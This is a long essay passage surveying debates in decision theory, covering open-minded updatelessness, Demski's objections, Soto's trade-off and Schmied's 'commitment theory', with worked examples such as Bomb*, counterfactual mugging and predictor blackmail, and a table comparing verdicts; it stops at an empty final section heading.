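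Open-minded Alice may therefore change her prior when she becomes aware of a new possibility, and change her policy to match, but she may not update on the observation that made her aware of it. Suppose she decides that the right prior for the crazy predictor was 5%. Always daring was then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this policy and swerved, so anyone who updated on the predictor's daring would conclude that he was crazy and swerve. Alice accepts the crash, just as an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. She also can't revise her past actions, so she chooses only among policies that fit them.

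Alice's decision now depends on how she sets the revised prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. They mention dividing the probability equally as a simple but unrealistic method. She might do better to consider what kinds of evolution or training could have produced the predictor. Another well-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires an agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses when she adds a new one. This doesn't tell Alice how likely the crazy predictor is, and some philosophers object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

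A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* pointed out that the proposal fits well with Meacham's cohesive decision theory, in which an agent follows the strategy that is best by the credences she ought to have without evidence. On this reading, an open-minded agent keeps the commitment she would have made earlier if she had thought of possibilities that only occurred to her later. This removes some of what makes a commitment useful. When Alice throws out her steering wheel in a game of Chicken, she influences Bob because she can't get it back, however much she learns.

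### Making others aware

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. He knows that if he dares, she will think of the crazy predictor, revise her prior and swerve. He therefore dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 a closed-minded driver would have got. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that prevents this, in which she sticks to her original policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit her. In this game she would always dare, even though swerving would be better under her revised prior. They prove no general theorem, but their example shows that acting on a revised prior can conflict with avoiding exploitation. They prefer the exploitable version, which leaves Alice 1 worse off against a normal predictor but 9 better off against a crazy one.

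A reader called Dagon objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in an adversarial game. If Alice doubts that she has thought of every kind of opponent, she can account for that doubt when she decides whether to commit. Macé and colleagues agreed that she should include a catch-all hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. This hypothesis would make her more cautious at the start, but it does not settle what she should do once she thinks of a specific alternative.

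Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again, with agents trying to shape each other's awareness instead of each other's evidence. An agent who knows that others are open-minded can commit to a strategy they have never considered. When the others find out, they revise their priors to include it and conclude that they should give way. Macé and colleagues replied that this only gives others a reason to tell Alice things she would have wanted to know from the start. Had she been aware of crazy predictors all along, she would have swerved, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that as well.

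This shows that an open-minded agent is no worse off than a fully aware one with the same prior. It doesn't remove the incentive Kokotajlo pointed out, to be the first to adopt a frightening strategy. He allowed that influencing someone's prior might be harder than influencing what she believes after updating, since a threat she had already thought of would leave her prior unchanged.

### A prior that prevents learning

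An agent's prior can be a poor guide even if she has thought of every possibility. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that the Predictor from counterfactual mugging returns every week with the same offer, always about the same coin toss. By the agent's prior, each payment is as good a bargain as the first, so an agent who follows UDT pays forever. After a hundred weeks, she has lost $10,000 for the sake of a result she knew all along had not happened. Many people who would pay once would have stopped by then.

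Demski's second example concerns an agent who initially gave equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on what she observes. She finds herself on Earth, where the Predictor offers a single game of counterfactual mugging. Before she knew where she lived, her two policies had these values, where L is the lizards' reward in dollars:

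pay on Earth: 0.5 × 4,950 = 2,475

refuse on Earth: 0.5 × L

She refuses if L is more than $4,950. No amount of evidence that she lives on Earth will change this.

People who say that an updateless agent will pay in counterfactual mugging usually assume that her prior matches the probabilities in the story. But a real agent has to learn what problem she faces, so she needs a broad prior. That prior will probably include some strange worlds, and she may keep making sacrifices for them all her life.

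Demski considers a compromise called eventual learning, in which the agent stays updateless about recent observations but eventually updates on each of them. If the delay is a year, she pays the weekly Predictor for a year and then stops, though she would still pay whenever it tossed a new coin. She would also stop caring about the lizards after a year on Earth. Demski offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

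One objection is that an agent who will update later has a reason to stop herself, since by her present prior the updates will make her policy worse. Demski replies that this is a good reason only if the prior deserves her trust. People are often unsure which prior they would endorse on reflection, and it makes little sense to commit for life to a first attempt at one. This is a good argument against trusting an arbitrary prior, but the agent still needs some way to tell a mistake in her prior from bad luck. Otherwise, after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging, she could persuade herself that she should have expected tails.

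### What Dai thought UDT left unsolved

By 2023, Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. He thought it had revealed several new problems without solving any of them. UDT cannot represent selfishness, and it assumes that an agent knows her own source code. Humans don't know theirs, so it is unclear how they should work out which other people's choices are correlated with their own.

Another of his problems casts doubt on the claim that updateless agents do better. Suppose that nine people in ten follow UDT and the rest are causalists, and that nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once. With the payoffs from Topper's simulation (7 each if both cooperate, 4 each if both defect, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator), followers of UDT cooperate, because if they all defected they would get only 4. The average scores are

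UDT: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4

CDT: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

A causalist in this population doesn't want to become an updateless agent. The followers of UDT here can't recognize one another, unlike the followers of FDT in Topper's simulation. One reader replied to Dai that a cheat always benefits when others mistake it for one of their own. This may explain the result, but it doesn't give the causalist a reason to change.

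### When to let information matter

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on versions of UDT that are updateless about logic, argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the difficulties with commitment come from a trade-off that no decision theory can avoid. An agent who lets her action depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but others may exploit the way she responds. Ignoring the information protects her from this, but she may then make a mistake that the information would have prevented.

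In the game of Chicken, Alice gains 1 by ignoring the predictor's move if he responds to her policy, and loses 9 if he is going to dare anyway. She should ignore his move only if she thinks the first kind of predictor is more than nine times as likely as the second. To judge this well, she needs to learn about the predictors she might meet. But if her policy depends on what she learns, they may be able to exploit that too.

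Yudkowsky commented that Soto had made updateless agents seem afraid of information. He said they can learn whatever they like, because they react to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the question was when they should let what they learn affect what they do. Reading everything and then deciding what to use does not help, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had read. The agent has to decide beforehand, using a prior that may be badly wrong. Agents with different priors will decide differently, so their policies may clash even if each policy is the best by its own agent's prior.

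Greater intelligence might not solve this. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a player improves, but beating an equally capable copy of itself does not. Soto thinks bargaining may be more like playing the copy, because agents who get better at finding agreements also get better at exploiting each other. Whether agents improve faster at cooperation or exploitation is an open question, which his argument doesn't settle.

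A reader of Soto's post suggested that agents should update on the results of their calculations but not on their observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and they would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging. They would refuse to pay in Nesov's version with a digit of pi, which the reader was willing to accept. Soto answered that there may be no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that an agent who follows this rule could lose to others who don't. The reader did not see why a few such opponents should matter much. If they are rare, the rule seems a reasonable tradeoff, but an agent would have to learn about other agents to know how rare they are.

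## Commitment theory and its treatment of the problems, 2026

Dai, Macé and Soto all asked which policy an agent should keep to and how far later discoveries should change it. Elias Schmied thinks these are good questions but do not belong to decision theory. In 2026 he proposed calling the study of what an agent should be committed to "commitment theory", and keeping decision theory for the question of which act is rational. He reads Dai's move from single acts to whole policies as an attempt to specify what it would have been good to precommit to. He reads Macé and colleagues' work on open-mindedness the same way, although he doubts that it succeeds.

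He wanted to end an impasse over Bomb, in which critics found FDT's advice absurd and defenders insisted it made sense. People on both sides already suspected the two camps were answering different questions. MacAskill had written that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought academic philosophers ignored theories like FDT largely because they disagreed about what decision theory is for.

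### The great commitment

Schmied's argument starts with a blackmailer and goes through six steps:

1. A near-perfect Predictor knows something embarrassing about an agent and threatens to publish it unless she pays $100. The threat costs the Predictor a little to make, so it threatens only people it expects to pay.
2. If she can fix her response beforehand, she should commit to refusing, because the Predictor will then leave her alone. Causalists, evidentialists and followers of FDT all agree about this.
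3. There are other situations in which an earlier commitment would lead to a better outcome.
4. She should therefore make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Schmied calls this the great commitment.
5. She should make it as soon as possible, before she gets into such a situation.
6. Once she has made it, she behaves as a follower of FDT would.

Schmied calls the fourth step tautological, since it must be good to precommit to whatever it would be good to have precommitted to. But this is a tautology only if "good" refers to one time and one set of probabilities. In Greene's nested Newcomb problem, the agent would have done well to commit before both predictions to accepting the $1,000, but to commit between them to refusing it. Schmied deliberately leaves such details open and says that commitment theorists should work them out.

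Even in the blackmail case, the right commitment depends on the numbers. Suppose that publication would cost the agent H dollars, and that the Predictor is right with probability p about payers and refusers alike. A payer loses 100p on average and a refuser loses (1 − p)H, so refusing is better when

H < 100p / (1 − p)

If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, she should commit to refusing unless publication would cost her more than $9,900. If it is right only 60% of the time, the limit is $150. The great commitment therefore requires her to refuse only those blackmailers she would have done well to commit to refusing.

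### What Schmied gives up and what he keeps

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that refusing to pay is the rational act. Schmied drops this claim. In his account, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how "we should force our future selves to be irrational". His agent can pay the driver in the desert story while thinking that paying is irrational.

Schmied also drops two ideas that people use to make sense of FDT's advice: that the agent's choice affects what the Predictor did in the past, and that it benefits other versions of her who exist elsewhere. A commitment theorist can believe that there is only one reality and that its past is fixed. The only claim about what people should do that she has to accept is that they should make the great commitment. Schmied says that she will still agree with followers of FDT "on all actual decisions".

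Parfit had similarly held that the traveller should make himself into someone who will pay, even though paying will be irrational. Schmied replaces many separate changes of character with a single commitment. He adds that, when the time comes, the agent might be moved by a sense of "acting correctly", which is something like loyalty to her past self and does not depend on what she would gain.

In Parfit's robber story, a man needed a drug to make himself act irrationally. Schmied thinks that a realisation could be enough. People tell themselves in the evening to get up early, and this can get them out of bed even if they don't feel like it in the morning. He says that brains are physical systems and that thinking can change what they do later.

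Kavka would probably not have accepted this example. Someone who gets up early usually has a reason, such as a train to catch, whereas the person who drinks the toxin has no reason left by the afternoon. The example shows that a resolution can overcome reluctance, but not that it can overcome all of a person's reasons. Schmied could say that loyalty gives her a reason to drink. But if she cares enough about loyalty to outweigh the toxin's effects, even a causalist could tell her to keep the commitment, and keeping it would no longer be irrational. He therefore needs loyalty to motivate her without counting as one more thing she wants.

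He offers the account as a bridge between the two camps, not as his own final view. Philosophers can use it to keep something valuable from FDT, and followers of FDT can use it to introduce their ideas to people who find the theory absurd. In a footnote, he says the account ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics, and that the LessWrong view is closer to the truth. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his summary of the post and its two sequels, calls commitment theory a "mundane and uncontroversial" place to start.

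### The hitchhiker, the boxes and the coin

In Schmied's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver is a Predictor and the reward is $1,000. At the cash machine, the traveller would like to keep his money. But he sees that he would have committed to paying, because the Predictor would otherwise have left him in the desert. He has made the great commitment, so he pays, and he realises that this is probably why he is alive.

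The same commitment covers the traveller who was unconscious during the rescue and learned about the reward only at home. Under McClennen's theory he has no reason to pay, because he made no plan. Under Schmied's account he has a reason if he made the great commitment before he went into the desert, even if he had never thought about deserts or drivers. Meacham and Greene could also tell him to pay, but only by appealing to a commitment he never made. Schmied's account relies on an actual commitment, although what it requires depends on what the traveller would have committed to in each case.

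In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the million and leaves the thousand, as a follower of FDT does. She leaves it because she committed herself to doing so, and she can accept that the million will be hers whatever she does now. Unlike a follower of FDT, she does not have to suppose that she would probably be looking at an empty box if she chose differently.

In counterfactual mugging, a commitment to pay on tails was worth $4,950 before the toss. An agent who has made the great commitment should therefore pay, even if she first hears of the game after losing. Schmied is particularly interested in a deterministic coin, which was never going to land heads. The committed agent should still pay in this case, because she considers what would have been best given what she knew before the toss.

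He thinks commitment theory does better here than FDT as many people understand it. They model FDT on Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory, in which the agent first updates on tails, so she gives heads no weight and refuses to pay. The formula in the 2017 paper doesn't have this problem. If the "coin" is a digit of pi that the agent already knows, it is much less clear what the great commitment requires.

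### Bomb*

Schmied's Bomb* is a modified version of MacAskill's Bomb. The agent is still alone in the universe, and the Predictor's error rate is the same. But Schmied specifies that the Predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left, which the original left ambiguous. He also leaves out the simulation, so she has less reason to think that she might be simulated.

The Predictor leaves no note either, and she sees the bomb through the side of the box. Right contains a glitter bomb instead of costing her $100. If she takes Right, the glitter will cover her and her living room, and she will spend hours cleaning up.

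Schmied tells the story through her thoughts. At first she only wants to live, so she decides to set off the glitter. Then she remembers that the Predictor forecast her choice and that the great commitment therefore applies, so she asks what her past self would have committed to. Committing to Right would almost certainly have led to hours of cleaning, while committing to Left would almost certainly have led to an empty box, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. She has always been willing to accept tiny risks for ordinary benefits, so she would have committed to Left.

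She concludes that the Predictor has made a mistake. She reaches for Right anyway, but finds she can't betray her past self, so she takes Left and dies. Schmied notes that a person who would never have accepted even that risk can imagine a less terrible outcome than burning. He adds that in real life, anyone who seemed to be in this situation should seriously wonder whether they had gone mad.

Bomb* has much the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but it feels different. An agent who sees a million and leaves the thousand does what the Predictor forecast, so her act fits with what she sees, whereas an agent who sees the bomb and takes Left does the opposite of what it forecast. If the Predictor were infallible, nobody who would take Left could see the bomb. Schmied describes the agent who sees the bomb and takes Left as in an "impossible reality", whereas the agent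 who sees the million only has to make a possible one real.

Schmied's account does make the agent's behaviour easier to understand. FDT's defenders have to say that burning to death is the rational choice, whereas Schmied's agent can agree with MacAskill that taking Right would be better for her, and even rational. She dies because she has become someone who keeps this commitment, as a soldier might die at a post that no longer matters.

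It gives less reason to think that she should keep the commitment. People admire loyalty, but they also expect it to give way when the sacrifice is great enough. Someone who has promised herself to reach the top of a mountain should turn back if the weather becomes deadly. Schmied accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the great commitment if it meant dying. He still recommends trying to become attached to it strongly enough to take Left, because she would have wanted this beforehand.

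### Commitments and counterfactuals

Schmied limits commitment theory to the question of whether an agent should judge her options before or after taking account of what she has observed. He calls the dispute between EDT and CDT a problem of counterfactuals and leaves it to decision theory.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a problem about counterfactuals. An evidentialist cooperates without any commitment, and a causalist would not commit to cooperating even if she could. An evidentialist would take her own commitment to cooperate as evidence that her twin is making it too, so she would consider it $999,000 better than a commitment to defect. The great commitment therefore requires cooperation only if the agent already thinks that her twin's choice varies with hers.

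This also settled Schmied's doubt about "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant strangers because they reason the way she does. In the discussion of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a reader questioned his view that such cases require a commitment made before the agents could have known about each other. Schmied agreed that the cases look like a larger twin prisoner's dilemma, and that the right counterfactuals would be enough without such a commitment.

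XOR blackmail is a problem about commitment, although philosophers have used it to argue against EDT. The evidentialist pays only because she judges her options after the letter has arrived, and if she had made the great commitment, she would throw the letter away. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, the first of the two sequels, Schmied therefore treats the case as a counterexample to updating rather than to EDT.

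Newcomb's original problem involves both questions, since an evidentialist takes one box without a commitment and a causalist needs one.

Schmied claims that commitment theory and FDT give the same practical advice, but he adds in a footnote that this holds only if the committed agent also has the right counterfactuals. He thinks combining commitment theory with EDT "just works". But a causalist can make the same great commitment and still defect against a twin who came to reason like her independently, while a follower of FDT would cooperate.

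### Global CDT

MacAskill's global CDT, which evaluates dispositions as well as acts, seems close to commitment theory. On both accounts, the traveller is right to be the kind of person who pays, but acts irrationally when he pays. Schmied objects that global CDT evaluates personalities, dispositions, rules and procedures separately, and so loses the simple idea that one should act as one would have precommitted to act.

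He also thinks global CDT fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, she sees no advantage in being disposed to pay, because heads did not happen and, given determinism, never could have. He adds that dispositions and rules can fail in situations that nobody anticipated when adopting them, whereas an updateless agent works out the right precommitment anew in each situation.

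These objections are weaker than they look. Before the toss, an agent who doesn't know the result has good reason to be disposed to pay, whether or not the coin is deterministic. Global CDT goes wrong only if she waits until after the toss to choose her dispositions, when she would also gain nothing by making the great commitment. If she can make a general commitment in advance, she can also acquire a general disposition to do whatever it would have been good to be disposed to do. Global CDT would recommend that disposition whenever having it caused enough good. The great commitment may therefore be something a follower of global CDT should make, rather than an alternative to the theory.

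### Dispositions and resolute choice

Schmied expects the same objections to apply to Fisher, Gauthier, Parfit and McClennen, though he says he has not read all of their work in full. One of his readers defended Fisher's disposition-based theory, arguing that a single disposition for every possible decision, with its "critical point" at the beginning of time, would serve the same purpose as the great commitment. Schmied agreed that something like this would work, and that the psychological attachment he describes is rather like a disposition. He still preferred one commitment to many dispositions because a single vague commitment can cover cases that its maker did not foresee.

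His differences with Gauthier and McClennen are clearer. Gauthier's revised test forbids taking Left in both Bomb and Bomb*. McClennen would let the agent take Left only if she had planned to. Both also hold that when an agent should keep to her plan, doing so is rational.

Philosophers have argued for that last claim in several ways, which Andreou surveys in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Some argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. Others argue that if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational to act on it even against one's present preferences. If any of these arguments succeeds, Schmied did not need to concede that the committed act is irrational. If they all fail, his account is unaffected, because it requires that people be capable of resoluteness, not that resoluteness be rational.

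### Cohesive decision theory

Schmied thinks FDT's closest academic relative is Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which seems to recommend the same choices apart from differences over counterfactuals. He objects that it still evaluates acts, so it implies that taking Left in Bomb* is rational. He also thinks it looks unmotivated without examples that build up the idea of loyalty to one's past self.

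The first complaint is fair, but it matters only to someone who finds it easier to believe that she should be committed to burning than that burning is rational. The second is about presentation. Meacham's account is stronger on substance, because he gives a formula for comparing strategies and discusses whose credences it should use, while Schmied leaves both to later research. Schmied's account also faces at least one of the same difficulties as Meacham's. The alcoholic would have done well to precommit to visiting the bar without drinking, so the great commitment seems to require her to go, even if only her resolve would stop her from drinking.

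### Agents who never made the commitment

Cohesive decision theory and the great commitment differ more sharply when the agent has made no commitment. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied imagines an AI that a Predictor blackmails as soon as it is created, before it can bind itself to anything. A person who has never thought about blackmail is in the same position. FDT and the evidential version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory both recommend refusing. Commitment theory does not, because the agent has no past commitment to be loyal to.

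Schmied says that this is the only kind of case in which FDT conflicts with an ordinary view of the world. People who follow FDT may do better on average, but that is a reason to become such a person in advance. It does not obviously give a reason to refuse to someone who has already received the threat. He sees three ways to supply one:

- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing she prevents the blackmail in those.
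- There is only one reality, but her refusal makes it the case that the blackmail never happened.
- She may be the abstract computation behind her choice, which determines whether the blackmail happens in the physical world.

These are all claims about what exists or how the past depends on the present, and Schmied thinks something like them is true. He sets aside Predictors that run a detailed simulation, since the agent could then refuse for the ordinary reason that she might be simulated. He criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for presenting FDT as though it needed no such claims.

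Their defenders can reply that every decision theorist has to consider what would happen if an agent did something she will not do. Schmied answers that a follower of FDT who imagines refusing a perfect blackmailer supposes that her choice could make her present situation impossible, which a causalist never does. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that FDT requires any of his three views. A follower of FDT could treat the supposition as a way of comparing policies and deny that it describes anything real. She would then have to explain why someone who has already received the threat should care which policy is best.

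### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the Predictor is accurate enough for the agent's policy to matter, and that the committed agent made the great commitment before the prediction, coin toss or letter. It also assumes that the resolute chooser had made a plan for the particular problem by then, and before she learned the digit of pi. Without a plan, she does what the CDT column shows. A question mark means the verdict depends on how the theory is interpreted, which is unsettled.

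| Problem | CDT | EDT | Resolute choice | Cohesive theory | UDT | FDT | Commitment theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, closed box | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box (?) | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, transparent | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box (?) | One box | One box | One box |
| Hitchhiker | Keep money | Keep money | Pay | Pay (?) | Pay | Pay | Pay |
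| Blackmail by a Predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse (?) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay (?) | Pay | Pay (?) | Pay |
| The same with a digit of pi | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Unclear (?) | Refuse (?) | Unclear (?) | Unclear (?) |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Either (?) | Either (?) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Either (?) |
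| Bomb* | Right | Right | Left | Left (?) | Left | Left | Left |

Most of the question marks under cohesive theory are there because its two versions can give different verdicts. The evidential version gives the verdicts shown, but the causal version does so only if following a strategy could have influenced the prediction.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, resolute choice, cohesive theory and commitment theory all recommend cooperating if the agent treats her choice as evidence about her twin's, and defecting if she considers only what her choice causes. FDT's recommendation in counterfactual mugging is uncertain because some people interpret the theory as having the agent update on the coin toss.

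In the digit-of-pi problem, the verdict depends on whether an agent may set aside a calculation she has already done. Commenting on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai pointed out that early versions of UDT do update on logical facts, so an agent following them would refuse to pay once she had worked out the digit. He had tried to change this in a later version, but did not find the result very satisfying.

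The table shows what each theory recommends. It doesn't show which theory's followers do better, which *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues depends on the counterfactual one has in mind. Suppose a miracle overrode the agent's programming in Bomb* just as she was about to choose. She would do better if it made her take Right. If the miracle had changed her programming before the Predictor made its forecast, she would almost certainly have done better as someone who takes Left.

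## Objections to commitment theory and the replies, 2026

Commitment theory matches FDT in most of the standard problems only if the agent makes the great commitment before anyone predicts her. Yudkowsky's objection concerns a causalist who makes it after the prediction. Other readers asked whether the commitment has definite content, whether a person could keep it, and whether Schmied was right to call keeping it irrational.

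### A scan on Monday

Suppose that on Monday a Predictor scans a causalist's brain, forecasts whether she will take one box or two on Wednesday, and fills the closed box or leaves it empty. On Tuesday she reads about the great commitment and decides what to include in it. If someone scans her later in the week, a commitment to one-boxing will help cause a favourable forecast. But nothing she does on Tuesday can affect Monday's scan, so a commitment to take one box on Wednesday would only cost her $1,000. So she commits to taking one box when the prediction comes after Tuesday, and both boxes when it came before.

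She has modified herself to follow Son-of-CDT, the decision procedure a causalist would choose to adopt. A commenter on *Can you control the past* explains that this procedure "continues to neglect correlations that existed prior to self-modification". The expected winnings below assume that the Predictor is right 95% of the time.

| | Scan on Monday, boxes on Wednesday | Scan on Thursday, boxes on Friday |
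|---|---|---|
| Causalist who never commits | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Causalist who commits on Tuesday | $51,000 | $950,000 |
| Follower of FDT | $950,000 | $950,000 |

An evidentialist would include Monday's scan in her commitment if she did not yet know what was in the box, because committing to one-boxing would be evidence of a favorable forecast. If she had looked inside by Tuesday, she too would leave the scan out.

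Yudkowsky told Schmied that a causalist who makes a grand commitment becomes Son-of-CDT, "which is not the same as FDT and loses all precommitment races". Suppose that in a game of Chicken, Bob predicts on Monday that Alice will swerve, and so commits to driving on. When Alice makes her grand commitment on Tuesday, she treats Bob's commitment as a fixed fact and plans to swerve. A follower of FDT would drive on if Bob's commitment depended on accurately predicting her, so Bob would not have made it. If Bob had committed without predicting her, she would swerve too. But "all" is too strong, since Alice can still win against anyone who predicts her after Tuesday.

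Schmied replies that people hardly ever face Monday's scan. He says nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell someone who will make the great commitment from the very similar person who will adopt FDT. If the Predictor can't tell them apart, it treats them alike, and the causalist loses nothing by leaving Monday out.

How accurate the Predictor would have to be depends on the stakes. Let g be the probability that someone who will include Monday's scan finds the million, minus the probability for someone who won't. Leaving the scan out costs 1,000,000g on average and gains 1,000, so it is a mistake when g is above 0.001. Even a Predictor that could barely tell the two people apart would meet that threshold. In a more ordinary exchange, where the benefit is only twice what the agent has to give up, g would have to be above 0.5. A friend may know that the agent keeps her promises,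 but he is unlikely to know on Monday what exceptions she will write into a commitment she first hears about on Tuesday.

Schmied's answer is therefore convincing for most people in most situations. It doesn't make the two theories the same, and it is less reassuring about an AI, whose developers could run copies of it before it can commit to anything.

### An agent who had no time to commit

An AI that receives a blackmail threat as soon as it exists has no earlier chance to commit to refusing. Schmied concedes in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that commitment leads only to Son-of-CDT, which pays the blackmailer here. He argues that anyone who recommends refusing needs an unusual view of what is real or of how the past depends on the present.

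Several readers denied this. One thought the AI could have ordinary views about reality and judge acts in a "weird" way, by whether they belong to the strategy that wins most. Schmied asked in what sense refusing wins for an AI that has already received the threat, since refusing will leave it worse off. The first reader answered that the AI compares strategies in its model of the world, and refusing has the best outcome there. The AI doesn't have to believe in other realities, because it is modeling the reasoning of the blackmailer it actually faces.

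This describes a possible agent, but it gives an agent no reason to refuse unless that agent already judges acts by the strategies they belong to. Schmied also considers an agent who cares about alternate realities without claiming they exist. He calls this a formal trick, because people only care about things they believe, at some level, are real.

Another reader compared refusal to a move in poker. A good player sometimes rolls a die to decide whether to fold, because an opponent could exploit a player who always raised. Suppose she plays a single hand against an alien who will then leave forever, and the die tells her to fold although raising would earn more. The reader expected any game theorist to say that she should fold, and expected nobody to accuse the game theorist of metaphysics for saying so. Schmied replied that people have this intuition because poker is usually a repeated game,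 and that a game theorist who said this about a single hand would be wrong.

A simpler problem with the comparison is that the poker player gives up nothing by obeying the die, while the AI gives up a good deal by refusing. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so a player can mix folding and raising only if both have the same expected value against her opponent's strategy.

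A causalist might also reach FDT's verdict by changing her beliefs about who she is. Suppose Monday's scan produced a faithful simulation of her, and on Wednesday she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the Predictor to put the million in the real box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. As long as she cares about the real person's winnings, one-boxing is better by

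0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

and she doesn't need a commitment. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) extends this idea to Predictors that don't simulate anyone. It covers cases in which the prediction varies smoothly with the probability that the agent would choose each act. In all such cases, some assignment of probabilities to being herself or one of the things that depend on her choice makes the policy that was best beforehand acceptable to a causalist. The paper also proves that, under two reasonable-looking conditions on such beliefs, this can fail when the prediction changes abruptly.

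The mathematics works, but it requires strange beliefs about oneself, and most people would find it easier to make a commitment than to hold them. If the Predictor only studied her brain scan and ran no simulation, she would have to give some probability to being part of its reasoning. Schmied says a similar argument for refusing blackmail requires her to doubt whether her present experience is happening, which even Descartes did not doubt. A reader replied that "I think, therefore I am" is compatible with having a much smaller mind than one supposed, and that the part of her the Predictor models may be too simple to think "I am".

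### What it would have been good to precommit to

Schmied claims that the great commitment is a tautology. Whether he is right depends on when the agent judges the commitment, what she believes at that time, and what she thinks depends on the commitment, but his wording leaves all of these open.

It matters when the causalist makes her commitment. If on Tuesday she commits to "whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to", then read literally this might include Monday's scan, because on Sunday she would have wanted to be committed to one-boxing. But on Tuesday she has a reason to prefer a narrower commitment that leaves the scan out, and with that one she wouldn't behave as a follower of FDT would. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* makes the same point about a Predictor that goes by her genes. No commitment in her lifetime could influence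 its prediction, though one can imagine her choosing her genes before she was born.

One of Schmied's readers, who had thought of a similar commitment himself, noticed that such a commitment would make him updateless only about things he learned after making it. Suppose the Predictor in counterfactual mugging tells the agent on Monday that the coin landed tails, and will ask her for $100 on Wednesday. A commitment to pay, made on Tuesday, is worth −$100 to her. According to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, UDT in effect recommends what she would have precommitted to "without the benefit of any observations you have made about the universe", so it recommends paying. The narrower commitment avoided advice the reader thought insane, such as acting to control whether one exists, but he also thought it was inelegant and didn't go far enough.

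Another reader moved the standpoint further, to a "veil of ignorance" behind which the agent doesn't know which person she will be. If two strangers play a single prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 7 to each and mutual defection 4, both would agree behind the veil to cooperate, even if they don't reason alike. On Tuesday, a player who knew who she was and saw no connection between their choices would not commit to cooperating. Schmied said this idea was roughly updateless EDT, the view he also prefers.

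What the agent believes when she judges the commitment can matter just as much. In the discussion of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, one participant considered agents who cooperate with distant strangers because they reason alike. An agent who set aside everything she had observed might no longer have reason to think that her own values were common in the universe, and so might give more weight to other people's. Schmied replied that she would also no longer know that the universe was large, or that there were any distant strangers. He thought it made no sense to set aside one observation and keep the other, though he said he was still confused about the question. He may be right, but the great commitment doesn't specify how much an agent should set aside, and she is not updateless if she sets aside nothing and has little to reason with if she sets aside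 everything.

It also matters who else has made the commitment. A reader wondered whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide the money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A commitment to refusing less than $9 would have been good against a proposer who can predict him and would rather have $1 than nothing. But a proposer who has also made a great commitment might be committed to offering no more than $1, and then both would get nothing. This is a small commitment race, in which each player's commitment looks good only if the other hasn't made one.

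A third reader argued that a causalist and an evidentialist would make different commitments, and that the difference could have large consequences because only the evidentialist has a reason to cooperate with distant civilizations. He concluded that the old academic dispute between CDT and EDT might matter more than the LessWrong debate. Schmied answered that a causalist would cooperate too if she used "logical counterfactuals", on which her choice varies together with the output of similar reasoning elsewhere. That is true, but few academic causalists would accept logical counterfactuals. In effect, Schmied asks the causalist to adopt much of FDT before she makes the commitment.

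Even if all these details were settled, making the commitment would not be guaranteed to pay. A reader pointed out that one can always imagine a situation that punishes people for having made exactly this commitment. If it is worth G to the agent over her life, and with probability r someone will fine her F for having made it, it is worth making only when

G > rF

An agent who is fined for having the great commitment can't escape the fine by saying that the commitment tells her to do whatever would have been best, because the fine doesn't depend on what she does under it. The commitment still seems likely to benefit her, since such fines are rare, but it isn't beneficial by definition.

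Schmied regards the vagueness as an advantage. When a reader worried about locking in a bad commitment, he answered that anyone who later found something crazy in it could decide they had never meant to include that. This makes the commitment much safer to adopt. But most people would call it crazy to burn to death to avoid some cleaning, and a Predictor would foresee them deciding they hadn't meant to include it. Schmied could limit exceptions to mistakes that the agent would have recognised before she faced any particular problem, but then, with the bomb in front of her, she would have to tell a real mistake from a consequence she dislikes.

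### Keeping it in front of the bomb

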